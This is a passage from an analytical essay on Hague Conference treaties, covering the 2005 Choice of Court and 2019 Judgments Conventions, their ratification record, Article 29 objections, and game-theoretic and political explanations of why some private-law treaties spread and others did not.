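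The *Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements* (2005) excludes much of what had divided the delegates in 2001. Article 2 leaves out consumer and employment contracts, family matters, insolvency, competition law, the carriage of goods and most claims for personal injury. It also excludes the validity of patents and trade marks, and most infringement claims unless they concern a breach of contract. Article 11 lets a court refuse to enforce the part of an award that goes beyond actual loss. Worry about such awards had helped to end the British-American talks.

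The *Convention of 30 June 2005 on Choice of Court Agreements* needed two parties to enter into force. Mexico acceded in 2007, but no one else joined until the EU approved the convention in June 2015, and it entered into force that October. HCCH listed 39 parties in June 2026, and one more has joined since. The EU's approval accounts for 26 member states among the 39, so the total reflects 13 separate decisions to join. Of those, only the decisions by Mexico, Singapore and Bahrain came from outside Europe. China signed in 2017 and has not ratified.

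Brexit then made it unclear whether the treaty covered some contracts that name English courts. The British government deposited its own accession in case the country left the EU without a deal, suspended it three times, withdrew it in January 2020 and deposited a new one that September. The treaty covers only clauses concluded after it took effect in the chosen country. Britain dates that from October 2015, when it was an EU member, while the European Commission pointed to January 2021, so the disagreement affected more than five years of clauses. In March 2025 Belgium's highest court sided with the British view, as a lawyer reported on Conflict of Laws, but its ruling does not bind courts in other countries.

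### Three ways to opt out and one to opt in

The treaty lets states make four optional declarations, three of which reduce their duties. A declaration under Article 19 lets a state's courts refuse a case whose only connection with the country is the clause choosing its courts. One under Article 20 lets them refuse to enforce a foreign judgment in a dispute that was otherwise entirely domestic. So far, Monaco is the only party HCCH lists as having made either of these declarations.

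Article 21 lets a state exclude a subject from the treaty. The EU excluded insurance to protect small policyholders who have special rights under EU law, but it still applies the treaty to reinsurance, to clauses agreed after a dispute has begun and to large customers. A business counts as large if it exceeds two of three limits: a balance sheet of €6.2 million, a turnover of €12.8 million and 250 employees. Denmark, Moldova and the United Kingdom filed nearly identical declarations.

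An exclusion under Article 21 is reciprocal. If a state takes insurance out of the treaty, other parties need not honour insurance clauses that name its courts. This discourages broad exclusions, because a state's own courts lose the treaty's benefit on any matter it excludes. The EU still made an exclusion.

Article 22, by contrast, lets states extend the treaty to judgments based on non-exclusive clauses, which are common in banking. One clause, in a loan involving Etihad Airways, required the borrower to sue in England but left the lender free to sue elsewhere. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal suggested, without deciding, that the treaty did not cover such a clause. The negotiators knew that banks relied on these clauses, but they had no rule for the parallel lawsuits that can arise when a clause allows several courts.

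Their solution was to leave such clauses out of the rules on where to sue and to deal only with the judgment at the end. A state that makes an Article 22 declaration must enforce a judgment from another state that has made one, provided that:

- the non-exclusive clause named the court that gave the judgment;
- no other court allowed by the clause has already given judgment;
- no other such court has a case pending between the same parties on the same claim; and
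- the court that gave judgment was the first to receive the case.

Only Switzerland has used the opt-in, making the declaration when it joined in September 2024, nineteen years after the treaty was concluded. The declaration has no effect until another party makes one too (Celis 2024, *Switzerland accedes to the HCCH Choice of Court Convention*). Every government considering an Article 22 declaration faces the same difficulty, because the first to act gains nothing until another follows.

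Brand wants the United States to be the second. He argues that even a two-country arrangement would be valuable because Swiss banking is so large, and that it might persuade others to join. He sees no disadvantages. No country acted before 2024, which suggests that most governments saw little need for the arrangement, and the 2019 Judgments Convention now gives them another way to enforce such judgments. Brand replies that states may join one treaty without the other, as Switzerland has done, and that a losing party can exploit the boundary between the two by disputing whether a clause was exclusive. His reply is persuasive for countries that have joined only the 2005 treaty, but countries in both would mainly gain fewer arguments about definitions.

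### Why the United States has not ratified

The United States signed the Choice of Court Convention on 19 January 2009, but domestic obstacles have kept it from ratifying. Since 1938, state law rather than federal law has governed the enforcement of foreign money judgments in American courts. Many states base their laws on model acts written by the Uniform Law Commission (ULC), a body of state-appointed lawyers who work to make state laws more alike.

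The State Department and the ULC disagreed about who should write the rules implementing the treaty. Under the ULC's plan, which it called "cooperative federalism", Congress would pass a federal act and states could pass parallel acts (Coyle 2024, *Recent U.S. Developments Concerning the Hague Judgments Convention and COCA*). Federal law normally overrides state law, but here a state's approved act would replace the federal one within that state.

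The plan failed over the technical question of whether federal courts would apply the state act or the federal act in cases under the treaty. Federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states or countries, and they usually apply state law in them. The State Department did not want to present the treaty to the Senate without the ULC's support, since senators are wary of treaties that displace state law. The ULC would not support a plan that displaced state law, and neither side changed its position for years. Brand considers these internal negotiations at least as difficult as the international ones.

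The EU faced the same question of who decides, and declared that it had power over everything in the treaty. The US national government can also make treaties that override state law, as it did in 1970 when it joined the New York Convention on arbitration. The State Department was reluctant for political reasons, and the ULC could keep resisting partly because existing state laws worked well for foreigners seeking to enforce judgments. Delay hurts American firms that win at home and need to collect abroad, and they have no equivalent of the ULC to represent them in this dispute.

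After the United States signed the 2019 treaty in March 2022, the ULC set up a committee, with Coyle as reporter, to study how to implement it. The committee asked to reconsider the 2005 treaty as well. On 18 July 2024 the ULC's executive committee dropped cooperative federalism, endorsed the Choice of Court Convention and left the method of implementation to the State Department, with some conditions to preserve state law. The department put draft legislation to its advisers that October and prepared a bill and a report for the Senate in early 2025. In June 2026 the HCCH still listed the United States only as a signatory to the 2005 treaty, more than seventeen years after it had signed.

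## The 2019 Judgments Convention and its first ratifications

The Choice of Court Convention helps only firms that agreed on a court in advance. The contract for the packaging machine named no court, so its buyer needs a treaty that covers judgments more generally. The HCCH concluded one on 2 July 2019, eighteen years after the Judgments Project collapsed. The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving out the question of where a claimant may sue, which had been the hardest one in 2001.

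In von Mehren's classification, the 2019 Judgments Convention is a simple treaty. Each country's courts decide for themselves which cases they will hear, so a French citizen can still sue almost anyone in France. The treaty applies only when someone who has won a judgment in one country wants to enforce it in another.

### One judgment on its way to Rotterdam

Suppose the buyer of the machine is in Uruguay, which has joined the treaty, rather than Brazil, which has not. A Uruguayan court orders the Dutch seller to pay €400,000, and the buyer asks a Dutch court to enforce the order. The British government's *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024* (2024) reprints the treaty's text, which sets out what the Dutch judge must check.

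The judge starts by checking that the treaty was already in effect between the two countries when the buyer first sued. For Uruguay and the EU, that means the buyer must have filed the original suit on or after 1 October 2024.

Article 1 limits the Convention to civil or commercial matters and excludes tax, customs and administrative ones, so a regulator's fine does not qualify, whether it concerns food hygiene or AI safety. Article 2 excludes a long list of other subjects. Some, such as child support and wills, have Hague treaties of their own. Others had divided the delegates in 2001 or were too sensitive, including defamation, privacy, intellectual property, the activities of armed forces and most competition cases. A dispute between two firms over a faulty machine is covered, and would be even if the buyer were Uruguay's health ministry, because having a government as a party does not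 exclude the judgment.

An excluded subject may also arise as a preliminary issue in a case the treaty covers. If the seller had argued that the buyer's company was never validly formed, the treaty would still cover the judgment, even though it excludes disputes over the validity of companies. The Dutch court could, however, refuse to enforce any part of the judgment that depended on that issue.

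The judge must then find an accepted link between the Uruguayan court and the dispute. Article 5 lists thirteen, and one is enough. The main ones are:

- The losing party lived or had its seat in the country of the court, or had brought the claim there itself.
- The dispute arose from the work of a branch that the defendant had there. A subsidiary with its own legal personality does not count as a branch.
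- The defendant expressly accepted the court's authority during the case, or argued the merits without objecting in time.
- The defendant had to perform the disputed contractual obligation there, unless its dealings clearly had no "purposeful and substantial connection" to that country.
- The act that directly caused a death, an injury or damage to property took place there.
- The parties had named the court in a non-exclusive clause.

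If the seller promised to deliver and install the machine in Montevideo, the contract probably provides a sufficient link. If the buyer instead agreed to collect it at the port of Rotterdam, the buyer would have to find a different link.

The link for injuries covers a judgment only if the harmful act took place in the country whose court gave it. If the machine crushes a worker's hand in Montevideo because of a design error made in Rotterdam, the harmful act arguably took place in the Netherlands, so a Uruguayan judgment for the worker may not qualify. The 1999 draft would have let many such victims sue where they were hurt. To protect consumers and employees, the convention bars sellers and employers from relying on the place of performance, a clause in the contract or a failure to object to the court's jurisdiction when they enforce judgments against them.

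Once the judge finds a link, the Netherlands must enforce the judgment unless the treaty gives a ground for refusing. The judge may not reconsider whether the machine was really faulty. Under Article 7, a court may refuse if:

- the defendant did not receive notice of the claim in time to prepare a defence, or the claimant served the papers in a way that offends the enforcing country's fundamental principles;
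- the winner obtained the judgment by fraud;
- enforcement would be manifestly incompatible with public policy, for example because the trial was unfair;
- the parties had agreed to go to a court in another country; or
- the judgment conflicts with one from the enforcing country's own courts, or with certain earlier judgments from elsewhere.

Article 10 lets a court refuse to enforce damages that go beyond actual loss. If €100,000 of the €400,000 were punitive, the Dutch court could enforce the other €300,000. A court may also postpone enforcement, or refuse it for the time being, while an appeal is under way in Uruguay.

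The buyer needs fairly few documents: a certified copy of the judgment, proof that it is enforceable in Uruguay and a translation if the Dutch court needs one. If the seller never appeared, the buyer must also prove that the seller received notice. Dutch law governs the rest of the procedure, and the court must act "expeditiously". Like the Child Abduction Convention, the 2019 convention sets no penalty for delay.

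If the judgment fails one of these tests, the buyer can still try Dutch national law, because Article 15 lets countries recognise more judgments than the treaty requires. The one exception is ownership of land and buildings, where a party to the treaty may recognise only judgments from the country where the property is.

### What Article 29 allows

A general duty to enforce foreign judgments raises the same problem of trust between states that the 1971 treaty tried to solve. Under Article 29, the 2019 treaty applies between any two parties unless one of them files a notice refusing treaty relations with the other.

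Andorra, for example, deposited its instrument of accession on 13 May 2025, and according to Verdragenbank, the depositary notified the other parties three days later. Each then had twelve months to refuse treaty relations with Andorra. The Convention entered into force for Andorra on 1 June 2026, after that period ended. A joining state can also refuse relations with existing parties, but only when it deposits its own instrument. Neither side has to give reasons.

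HCCH's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Second Session* (2023), which contains the official explanatory report by professors Francisco Garcimartín and Geneviève Saumier, describes an example with three countries. The treaty already applies between States A and B when State C joins, and A files a notice against C. The treaty is then in force in all three countries, but it operates only between A and B and between B and C. Someone who wins a judgment in State C can use the treaty to collect in State B but not in State A.

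Some governments considered the power to refuse treaty relations with a particular country essential, and the others agreed to it so that more countries would join. The 2005 treaty has no such power because, HCCH explains, refusing a country would have defeated the treaty's purpose of giving effect to the companies' own choice of court. Under the 2019 treaty, a defendant may have to appear before a court it never chose.

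A party can withdraw its refusal of a partner at any time, but it cannot refuse one after the deadline. If a partner's courts later become corrupt, the party can only leave the treaty altogether or let its judges refuse judgments one at a time under Article 7. Under that article, the judge looks at the particular trial, and proving that one judge took a bribe is much harder than doubting a court system.

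A refusal also applies to a whole country or bloc. The EU is a single party for this purpose, so other parties cannot accept Germany and refuse Hungary, and an EU member cannot refuse anyone on its own. Spain does not recognise Kosovo as a state, for example, but only the EU as a whole could file a notice against Kosovo.

### Three ways to link pairs of countries

The HCCH has tried three ways to let governments choose their partners within one treaty. They differ mainly in what happens when a government does nothing. The last column uses the 103 parties to the Child Abduction Convention, which make 103 × 102 / 2 = 5,253 possible pairs.

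| Treaty | How two parties become linked | If governments do nothing | Steps needed to link all 5,253 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments (1971) | They negotiate a Supplementary Agreement | No link | 5,253 agreements |
| Child Abduction (1980) | The existing party declares that it accepts the newcomer | No link | Up to 5,253 declarations |
| Apostille (1961) | Automatically, unless the existing party objects to the accession within six months | Link | None |
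| Judgments (2019) | Automatically, unless the existing party objects within twelve months or the newcomer does so on joining | Link | None |

The figure for 1980 is an upper limit, because states that ratified that treaty are linked to each other without any declarations.

Nielsen's article on the 2019 treaty argues that the 1971 one probably failed mainly because its method was so cumbersome, and he finds the new one easy to use. The number of agreements supports his view, since each of the 5,253 would take up officials' time in two capitals. A declaration of acceptance takes much less work because one government can make it alone, but under the Child Abduction Convention governments have sometimes taken decades to make one.

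An invented example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose existing parties are willing to work with 95% of newcomers and would rather avoid the other 5%, but officials complete the paperwork in only 60% of cases. If each pair needs an acceptance, 57% of pairs become linked, or about 2,994. If each pair is linked unless someone objects, 97% become linked, or about 5,095.

Each method also produces a different kind of error. In the example, acceptance leaves out about 1,996 pairs that both sides would have welcomed, while objection creates about 105 links that a government would have refused if it had acted in time. An unwanted link does little harm for apostilles. For a judgment, it may cost a company money, though the company can still argue fraud or an unfair trial. Under the Child Abduction Convention, it could send a child to a country whose courts the other government distrusts,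 so the drafters in 1980 had a fair reason to prefer acceptance.

Objecting is also awkward because it puts a government's distrust on the public record, whereas a government that never accepts a newcomer can blame its workload. Some governments will therefore not object to partners they doubt, and their judges will have to deal with the doubtful cases. The many objections under the Apostille Convention suggest that governments can bear this embarrassment, at least when the subject is authenticating documents.

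### Eight decisions to join

The 2019 treaty entered into force on 1 September 2023. The table dates the eight deposits behind its 34 parties.

| Party | Deposit | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU, binding 26 member states | 29 August 2022 | 1 September 2023 |
| Ukraine | 29 August 2022 | 1 September 2023 |
| Uruguay | 1 September 2023 | 1 October 2024 |
| United Kingdom | 27 June 2024 | 1 July 2025 |
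| Albania | 13 February 2025 | 1 March 2026 |
| Montenegro | 21 February 2025 | 1 March 2026 |
| Andorra | 13 May 2025 | 1 June 2026 |
| Kosovo | 30 November 2026 | 1 December 2027 at the earliest |

Ukraine, Albania, Montenegro and Kosovo hope to join the EU, and aligning with EU law is part of that process. If they succeed, EU rules will govern judgments between them and other members, and the Hague treaty will matter only for their dealings with non-members. The treaty is open to every state, but so far the United Kingdom, Uruguay and Andorra are the only parties that joined without the incentive of EU membership.

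British firms have gained the most so far. The United Kingdom lost the European rules on judgments after it left the EU, and the justice minister Davies-Jones (2025) told Parliament that the treaty was the first new agreement in this field between the UK and the EU since then. Between the two, it covers only lawsuits that began on or after 1 July 2025. Commercial cases often take years, so many of the judgments it will help to enforce have not been issued yet.

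No party appears to have used Article 29. Verdragenbank records no objections, so the treaty operates between all 21 pairs of the seven parties for which it is in force. This is weak evidence that governments trust each other's courts, because the newcomers have been few and mostly European. A more divisive newcomer would be a stronger test. Russia signed in November 2021, three months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If Russia ratified, Ukraine could file a single notice to keep the treaty from operating between them and still apply it with every other party.

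Parties have made more use of Article 18, which lets a state exclude a specific subject if it has a strong interest in doing so and defines the subject narrowly. The EU and Andorra each exclude leases of business premises on their own territory, and Andorra also excludes employment judgments against employees. As in the 2005 treaty, exclusions are reciprocal, so the 2019 treaty does not require a British court to enforce a Spanish judgment about the rent of a shop in Madrid. Ukraine has declared that it cannot guarantee to apply the treaty in territory that Russia occupies or where fighting is taking place.

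Israel, Costa Rica, Russia, the United States and North Macedonia signed between March 2021 and May 2023 but have not ratified. Ratification by the United States would add the most, because of the size of its economy, but it depends on resolving the same dispute over state and federal law that has held up the 2005 treaty. Costa Rica has declared that, once it joins, its courts may require foreign claimants to deposit money for costs, which the treaty otherwise forbids.

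### A draft on parallel lawsuits

The 2019 treaty does not stop two courts from hearing the same dispute, and a party can sometimes benefit from starting a second case. If the Dutch seller sues in Rotterdam for a ruling that it owes nothing and wins, the Dutch court may refuse to recognize or enforce the Uruguayan judgment because it conflicts with the Dutch one, even if the Dutch judgment came later. While the Dutch case is still pending, the court may refuse or postpone recognition or enforcement because of that case only if it began first and the dispute has a close connection with the Netherlands.

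The HCCH set up a working group on this problem in 2021. According to Conflict of Laws (2026), its more than 60 experts met nine times and produced a draft treaty, on which the HCCH consulted the public from November 2025 to January 2026. Under the draft, the courts involved would work out which of them is more appropriate to hear the case. The text still has many square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed.

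In *Yes, in principle, but not quite there yet…*, Weller and Czubaiko-Güntgen analysed the 72 responses. Fourteen clearly supported the draft, and another 40 liked the idea but wanted substantial changes. Seven were seriously sceptical, seven opposed the project, and the rest took no clear position. The respondents were mostly scholars, judges and practising lawyers who chose to reply, so the figures are weak evidence of how governments will vote. Weller also submitted his own response in favour of a treaty.

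Much of the opposition came from common-law countries. Julia Dias, an English High Court judge, called the draft "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that national rules already work well. Two Swiss lawyers, Felix Dasser and Sébastien Oreiller, objected instead that a worldwide treaty should not adopt inefficient common-law ideas.

Supporters of a treaty disagreed about which court should decide where a case is best heard. Under one option, the first court to receive the case decides first, and the other courts may depart from its view under certain conditions. This option is predictable, but the Law Reform Institute, an American organisation, warned that litigants would rush to file in slow courts. Under the other option, any of the courts may make the assessment, and the first court need not. Scholars at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro thought this more respectful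 of the equality of states, but it could result in two courts each considering itself the better one.

They also disagreed about anti-suit injunctions, court orders that forbid someone to sue in another country. German scholars wanted to ban them between parties to the treaty, while an English commercial judge, Andrew Henshaw, wanted to keep them to make people honour their contracts. The European Association of Private International Law proposed a compromise that would ban only injunctions that conflict with a duty under the treaty.

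Richard Fentiman, a Cambridge professor, raised a problem that better drafting may not solve. Under the draft, judges compare only courts in countries that have joined. If the best court for a dispute is in a country outside the treaty, they would have to choose between two worse ones. Under national law, judges can consider courts in any country. The problem shrinks as more countries join, but the 2019 treaty shows how slowly that can happen.

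In March 2026 the Council on General Affairs and Policy put off its decision. According to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), members wanted a neutral analysis of the responses by the end of September, and the Permanent Bureau has since given them one. The Council meets again from 2 to 5 March 2027. If it approves the project, a committee of government experts will meet that autumn, and a diplomatic conference could follow.

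### Parentage work ends without a treaty

At the same meeting, the Council stopped a much older project on legal parentage. For example, a couple may have a child through a surrogate, a woman who agrees to carry the child for them, in a country where a court names the couple as the parents. Their own country may not accept that judgment, and the child may then have different legal parents in the two countries.

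The HCCH began preliminary research on legal parentage in 2010. Celis (2026), in *A few takeaways from the Conclusions & Decisions*, reports that the working group's final report included a draft convention. The group agreed that a treaty on the recognition of parentage judgments would be desirable, but some of its experts had fundamental differences over policy. *Hague Conference on Private International Law Suspends Project*, a note by the English law firm Louisa Ghevaert Associates, lists disagreements over safeguards, how far a country could check a foreign judgment and when it could refuse one.

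The Council decided not to move to formal negotiations "at this stage" and asked the Permanent Bureau to report on developments before its 2028 meeting. That wording leaves room to reconsider. The Council dropped protection orders from its agenda in 2018 with a similar reservation, then took them up again in 2026.

A power to refuse treaty relations with particular countries, like the one in Article 29, would probably not have saved the parentage project. That power helps a government that distrusts only some foreign courts. A government that objects to surrogacy itself would also object to a judgment from a country whose courts it trusts. It could ask to exclude surrogacy from the treaty, but the treaty would then do little for many of the families who need it most.

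## Why some of the treaties spread and others did not

The Apostille Convention reached 130 parties in 2026, while the choice-of-court treaty that the HCCH drafted four years after it has none. Part of the reason is what a government gains or loses when other governments cooperate. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, uses small tables to show these gains and losses.

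### Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

In a coordination game, each state does best by matching the others. Suppose countries A and B must each choose between a common certificate for public documents and their old consular stamps. Each cell lists A's gain first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| | B uses the certificate | B keeps the stamps |
|---|---|---|
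| A uses the certificate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps the stamps | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Once both countries use the certificate, neither gains by going back to the stamps on its own, so the agreement needs no penalties. But while both still use the stamps, neither gains by switching on its own, so they can stay with the worse arrangement indefinitely unless they switch together.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. Suppose two states must each decide whether to enforce the other's court judgments against its own firms.

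| | B enforces | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A enforces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A refuses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B enforces, A gets 4 by refusing and 3 by enforcing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by refusing and nothing by enforcing. A therefore does better by refusing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both refuse and get 1, although each would get 3 if both enforced.

The bargain can hold if it is repeated. Suppose B enforces A's judgments every year until A refuses to enforce B's, and then never enforces A's again. Let δ be what a gain of 1 next year is worth to A today. Enforcing every year is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, and refusing is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so enforcing is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. Even a rather short-sighted government would therefore cooperate, provided that B notices a refusal and responds to it.

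The Apostille Convention is the closest of the Hague treaties to a coordination game, because a standard certificate is useful only if foreign clerks recognise it. The Securities Convention was also an attempt at coordination, since lenders everywhere would gain from a single rule. But the EU preferred a different rule from the one in the treaty, and coordination can fail when the parties disagree about which rule to share.

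The Service and Evidence Conventions look more like a repeated prisoner's dilemma with low stakes. An office that delivers foreign court papers helps with someone else's lawsuit and gets nothing in return at the time. Basedow thinks these treaties spread because courts cannot avoid such problems or solve them alone. Judges and officials know that if they refuse to help, they can expect to be refused when they need help.

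There isn't the same pressure to enforce foreign judgments. A Dutch court that refuses to enforce a Uruguayan judgment loses nothing itself. The Uruguayan winner loses money, and if Uruguay retaliates, so does a Dutch company. Basedow adds that the officials who negotiate judgments treaties have no contact with their own governments' trade officials, who would have more reason to care about unpaid debts abroad.

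It is also unclear whether recognising foreign judgments is a prisoner's dilemma. Whincop (1999), in *The Recognition Scene*, contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with a model in which recognition is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning that a state never does worse by recognising foreign judgments, whatever other states do. State practice gives some support to both models. American courts have usually enforced foreign money judgments without a treaty. Chinese law demands reciprocity, and Simowitz (2019), in *Convergence and the Circulation of Money Judgments*, dates the first Chinese recognition of an American commercial money judgment to the summer of 2017. Stevens, in *Commanding International Judicial Respect*, built two game models and concluded that the United States should demand reciprocity too.

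The temptation not to comply is clearer with the Child Abduction Convention. Every government wants children abducted from its own country returned, but its judges may sympathise with the parent in front of them. The treaty spread anyway, perhaps because governments face few consequences when their courts are slow or reluctant to return children.

### Seven explanations

The games leave out much of what governments weigh when they consider a treaty. Seven other explanations cover some of these factors, and the Hague record includes an example that supports each explanation and one that counts against it.

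| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Joining changes little in national law | Apostille: one form replaces a chain of stamps; 130 parties | Judgments (1971): never obliged a court to enforce anything; 5 parties |
| Parties can choose their partners | Child Abduction: each party decides which acceding states to accept; 103 parties | Service: no power to refuse a single partner; 84 parties |
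| Organised groups want the treaty, or at least do not oppose it | Securities: European banks and the European Central Bank objected; 3 parties | Form of wills: no obvious lobby; 42 parties |
| The treaty gains value as others join | Choice of Court (2005): Mexico was alone for eight years, and 11 more parties followed the EU by June 2026 | Form of wills: courts apply it however few states have joined; 42 parties |
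| No rival treaty covers the subject | Sales (1986): competed with the UN sales convention; 2 parties | Child Abduction: a Council of Europe treaty dates from the same year; 103 parties |
| A bloc joins for all its members | Judgments (2019): the EU brought in 26 of the 34 parties | Apostille: no bloc has joined; 130 parties |
| Officials support the treaty after its adoption | Child Abduction: guides, surveys and regular meetings; 103 parties | Access to Justice (1980), on legal aid and court costs for foreign litigants: officials review it alongside the Service Convention; fewer than 30 parties |

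Basedow argues that treaties need continued support because cooperation depends on trust between the people who run them. Officials who have met are more likely to telephone each other and less likely to see a foreign request as an intrusion. He compares this with the agreements that competition authorities have signed since the 1970s, which were useful mainly because they made informal contact easier. However, wide membership also attracts support, since the HCCH has a small staff and good reason to spend its time on treaties that many countries already use.

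Bloc accession can hurt a treaty as well as help it. EU members gave the EU power over private international law in a 1997 treaty, so one EU decision can bring 26 states into a convention or keep them all out, as it did with the Securities Convention. Estrella Faria (2009) warned that if organisations in other regions took over such powers, negotiations between states could become negotiations between regions.

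### Who asks for a treaty

A government ratifies a treaty only if someone gets it onto the legislative agenda. *Political barriers in the ratification of international commercial law conventions* (Hoekstra, 2021) applies political science research on agendas to this problem. Most subjects reach the agenda through public opinion, press coverage or a sudden event such as a nuclear accident. Commercial treaties rarely have any of these, and politicians win few votes by ratifying them. Hoekstra concludes that governments act mainly because of lobbying by companies, trade associations and the organisations that draft the treaties.

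One of her examples is Britain, which has not joined the 1980 UN sales convention. The government consulted on joining in 1989 and 1997, and received 55 and 36 responses. Most were in favour, but with so few replies ministers had little reason to hurry, and the official position remained that Parliament had not found the time. Every company is both a buyer and a seller, so no industry stood to gain enough to campaign. Some British lawyers also had a reason to prefer existing English law, because it attracts foreign clients. In two-thirds of the cases before London's Commercial Court, neither side was British.

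Her best evidence for the power of industry is a treaty from outside the HCCH, the Cape Town Convention of 2001. It came from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation in Rome that drafts private-law treaties. The convention protects lenders and leasing companies that finance expensive mobile equipment, partly by recording their claims in an international register. Separate protocols adapt it to each type of equipment.

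UNIDROIT brought the aviation industry into the drafting of the aircraft protocol through an advisory group. Supporters could also cite an estimate that the protocol would save the industry $4 billion a year in borrowing costs. By 2021 the protocol had 76 ratifications. The satellite industry, by contrast, opposed the space assets protocol, which governments adopted in Berlin in 2012.

The space protocol is still not in force. It needs ten parties, and UNIDROIT's *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2026) lists two, Paraguay and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which joined in June 2026. Germany hosted the conference and signed the protocol but has not ratified it.

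The commission preparing the satellite register decided in 2017 to re-examine industry participation, which it considered key to winning support, according to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Space Protocol* (2026). A new group of experts began work in 2026 on a practice guide and events for industry and governments. UNIDROIT has promoted the protocol for years with lectures and consultations, but these efforts since its adoption have not made up for the lack of demand.

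The two protocols are hard to compare directly. The aircraft protocol is eleven years older, and almost every country has airlines, while few have companies that borrow against satellites. Airlines in countries that accept certain parts of the aircraft protocol can also qualify for cheaper export credit, but satellite operators get no such reward when their countries ratify. Hoekstra's other examples show that consulting an industry does not guarantee its support. Shipping companies had more say in the Rotterdam Rules, a UN treaty on carrying goods by sea, than in an earlier treaty on the subject. They still objected to the result, and only five states had ratified it by 2021.

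Denmark and Norway had prepared laws to implement the Rotterdam Rules but were waiting for other states to join first. This is a coordination problem, in which each country would join if the others did. Hoekstra thinks such problems help explain why successful commercial treaties tend to have 90 or more parties and unsuccessful ones fewer than 20, with few in between.

Some of the HCCH's treaties spread only moderately. Of the twelve compared at the start, three have more than 90 parties, four have fewer than 20 and five fall in between. If the EU were counted as one party, the 2005 Choice of Court and 2019 Judgments Conventions would fall below 20, but the Service, Evidence and Child Support Conventions would stay in the middle.

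### Depth against participation

Governments may also avoid treaties that require too much of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states mostly sign treaties that are easy to obey. They were replying to scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters because states obey most treaties with little of it. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. The paper measures a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

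In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries in a prisoner's dilemma start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Deeper treaties need stronger penalties, so a group that wants a deep treaty may do better to leave out countries that are likely to break it. That could explain why large treaties are often shallow, but Downs and colleagues wrote that they "do not know" whether states must choose between depth and wide membership.

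Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, answered a later version of the argument, in which states vote on a single policy for everyone. For example, eleven states might be ranked by how much pollution they would allow, with state 1 the strictest. If all eleven join, the vote settles on the limit that state 6 wants, because state 6 is in the middle. If only the five strictest join, the vote settles on state 3's much lower limit. Under this rule, each less strict state that joins weakens the treaty for the rest.

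Gilligan showed that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. In his model, states bargain over a separate limit for each member. A reluctant state can then join on easier terms without causing the others to do less, and the trade-off disappears. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, did not require its members to reach the same level of emissions.

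His distinction fits the Hague treaties fairly well, although he did not write about them. Parties to the Service Convention keep their own procedures, and Germany can refuse service by post without preventing Canada and the United States from using it with each other. The choice-of-law treaties on sales and securities required every party to adopt the same rule, and almost no countries joined. The wills convention also has one rule for everyone, but that rule accepts a will that is valid under any of several laws, and the convention reached 42 parties.

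Evidence from a much larger set of treaties also suggests that wide membership does not require weak treaties. *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) covers more than 200 global environmental treaties. Those with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect. Dispute settlement procedures and offers of financial or technical help increased ratifications. The data cover only concluded treaties, so they would not include a project that collapsed because it required too much of governments, like the HCCH's work on parentage.

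The legal scholar Paul Stephan doubted that much of this effort was worthwhile. In *The Futility of Unification and Harmonization in International Commercial Law* (Stephan, 1999), he argued that expert groups tend to produce either vague rules that constrain nobody or precise rules that favour particular interests. He preferred to give companies more freedom to choose which national law governs their contracts. His examples include the UN sales convention and the Hague Rules on shipping, neither of which the HCCH wrote.

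This criticism does not apply to most HCCH treaties because they do not deal with commercial law. Nor does it apply to the 2005 Choice of Court Convention, which helps companies hold each other to the court they agreed on. The Securities Convention came closest to Stephan's remedy, but the law that an investor and its bank choose also binds rival lenders, who had no part in the choice. His remedy would have the same problem wherever a contract affects outsiders.

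### Three comparisons

Comparing treaties on similar subjects makes it easier to see which explanations survive.

The 1971 and 2019 Judgments Conventions cover the same subject, and both let governments choose their treaty partners, but only the 2019 convention has ever applied between any two parties. The 1971 convention gave governments more freedom to choose partners, so that freedom cannot explain the difference.

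As Nielsen argued, the effort of using that freedom is a better explanation. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, argue that a single treaty offers every state the same terms no matter how burdensome compliance is for it, while separate deals can suit each pair of states but take more work to negotiate. States had to negotiate separate deals on top of the 1971 treaty, but the 2019 treaty doesn't require them.

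The EU's change of role is a rival explanation. The Brussels system drew European states away from the earlier treaty, whereas the EU and countries that hope to join it account for five of the eight decisions to join the later one. Basedow predicted in 2018 that few states would ratify a judgments treaty unless they could avoid unwanted partners. The negotiators gave them a way to do this, but few states have ratified the treaty. Some governments may refuse to join without this protection, but it does not give them a reason to join.

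The choice-of-court treaties of 1965 and 2005 also differ in their relation to the EU. Without the 26 states that came in through the EU, the 2005 treaty would still have 14 parties, while the 1965 treaty has none. The 2005 treaty also gained members faster after the EU joined, which fits the idea that a treaty becomes more useful as more states join. A clause naming the courts of Singapore is more useful to a company if German and French courts will honour it. But some of the later parties, such as Moldova, want to join the EU and may have joined the treaty for that reason.

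Competition from arbitration does not explain why the 1965 treaty failed and the 2005 one did better, because arbitration under the New York Convention was available to companies throughout. Basedow points out that arbitration does not help in many disputes, including most non-contractual ones and those over small sums. But a treaty limited to contracts between businesses covers the disputes for which arbitration works best.

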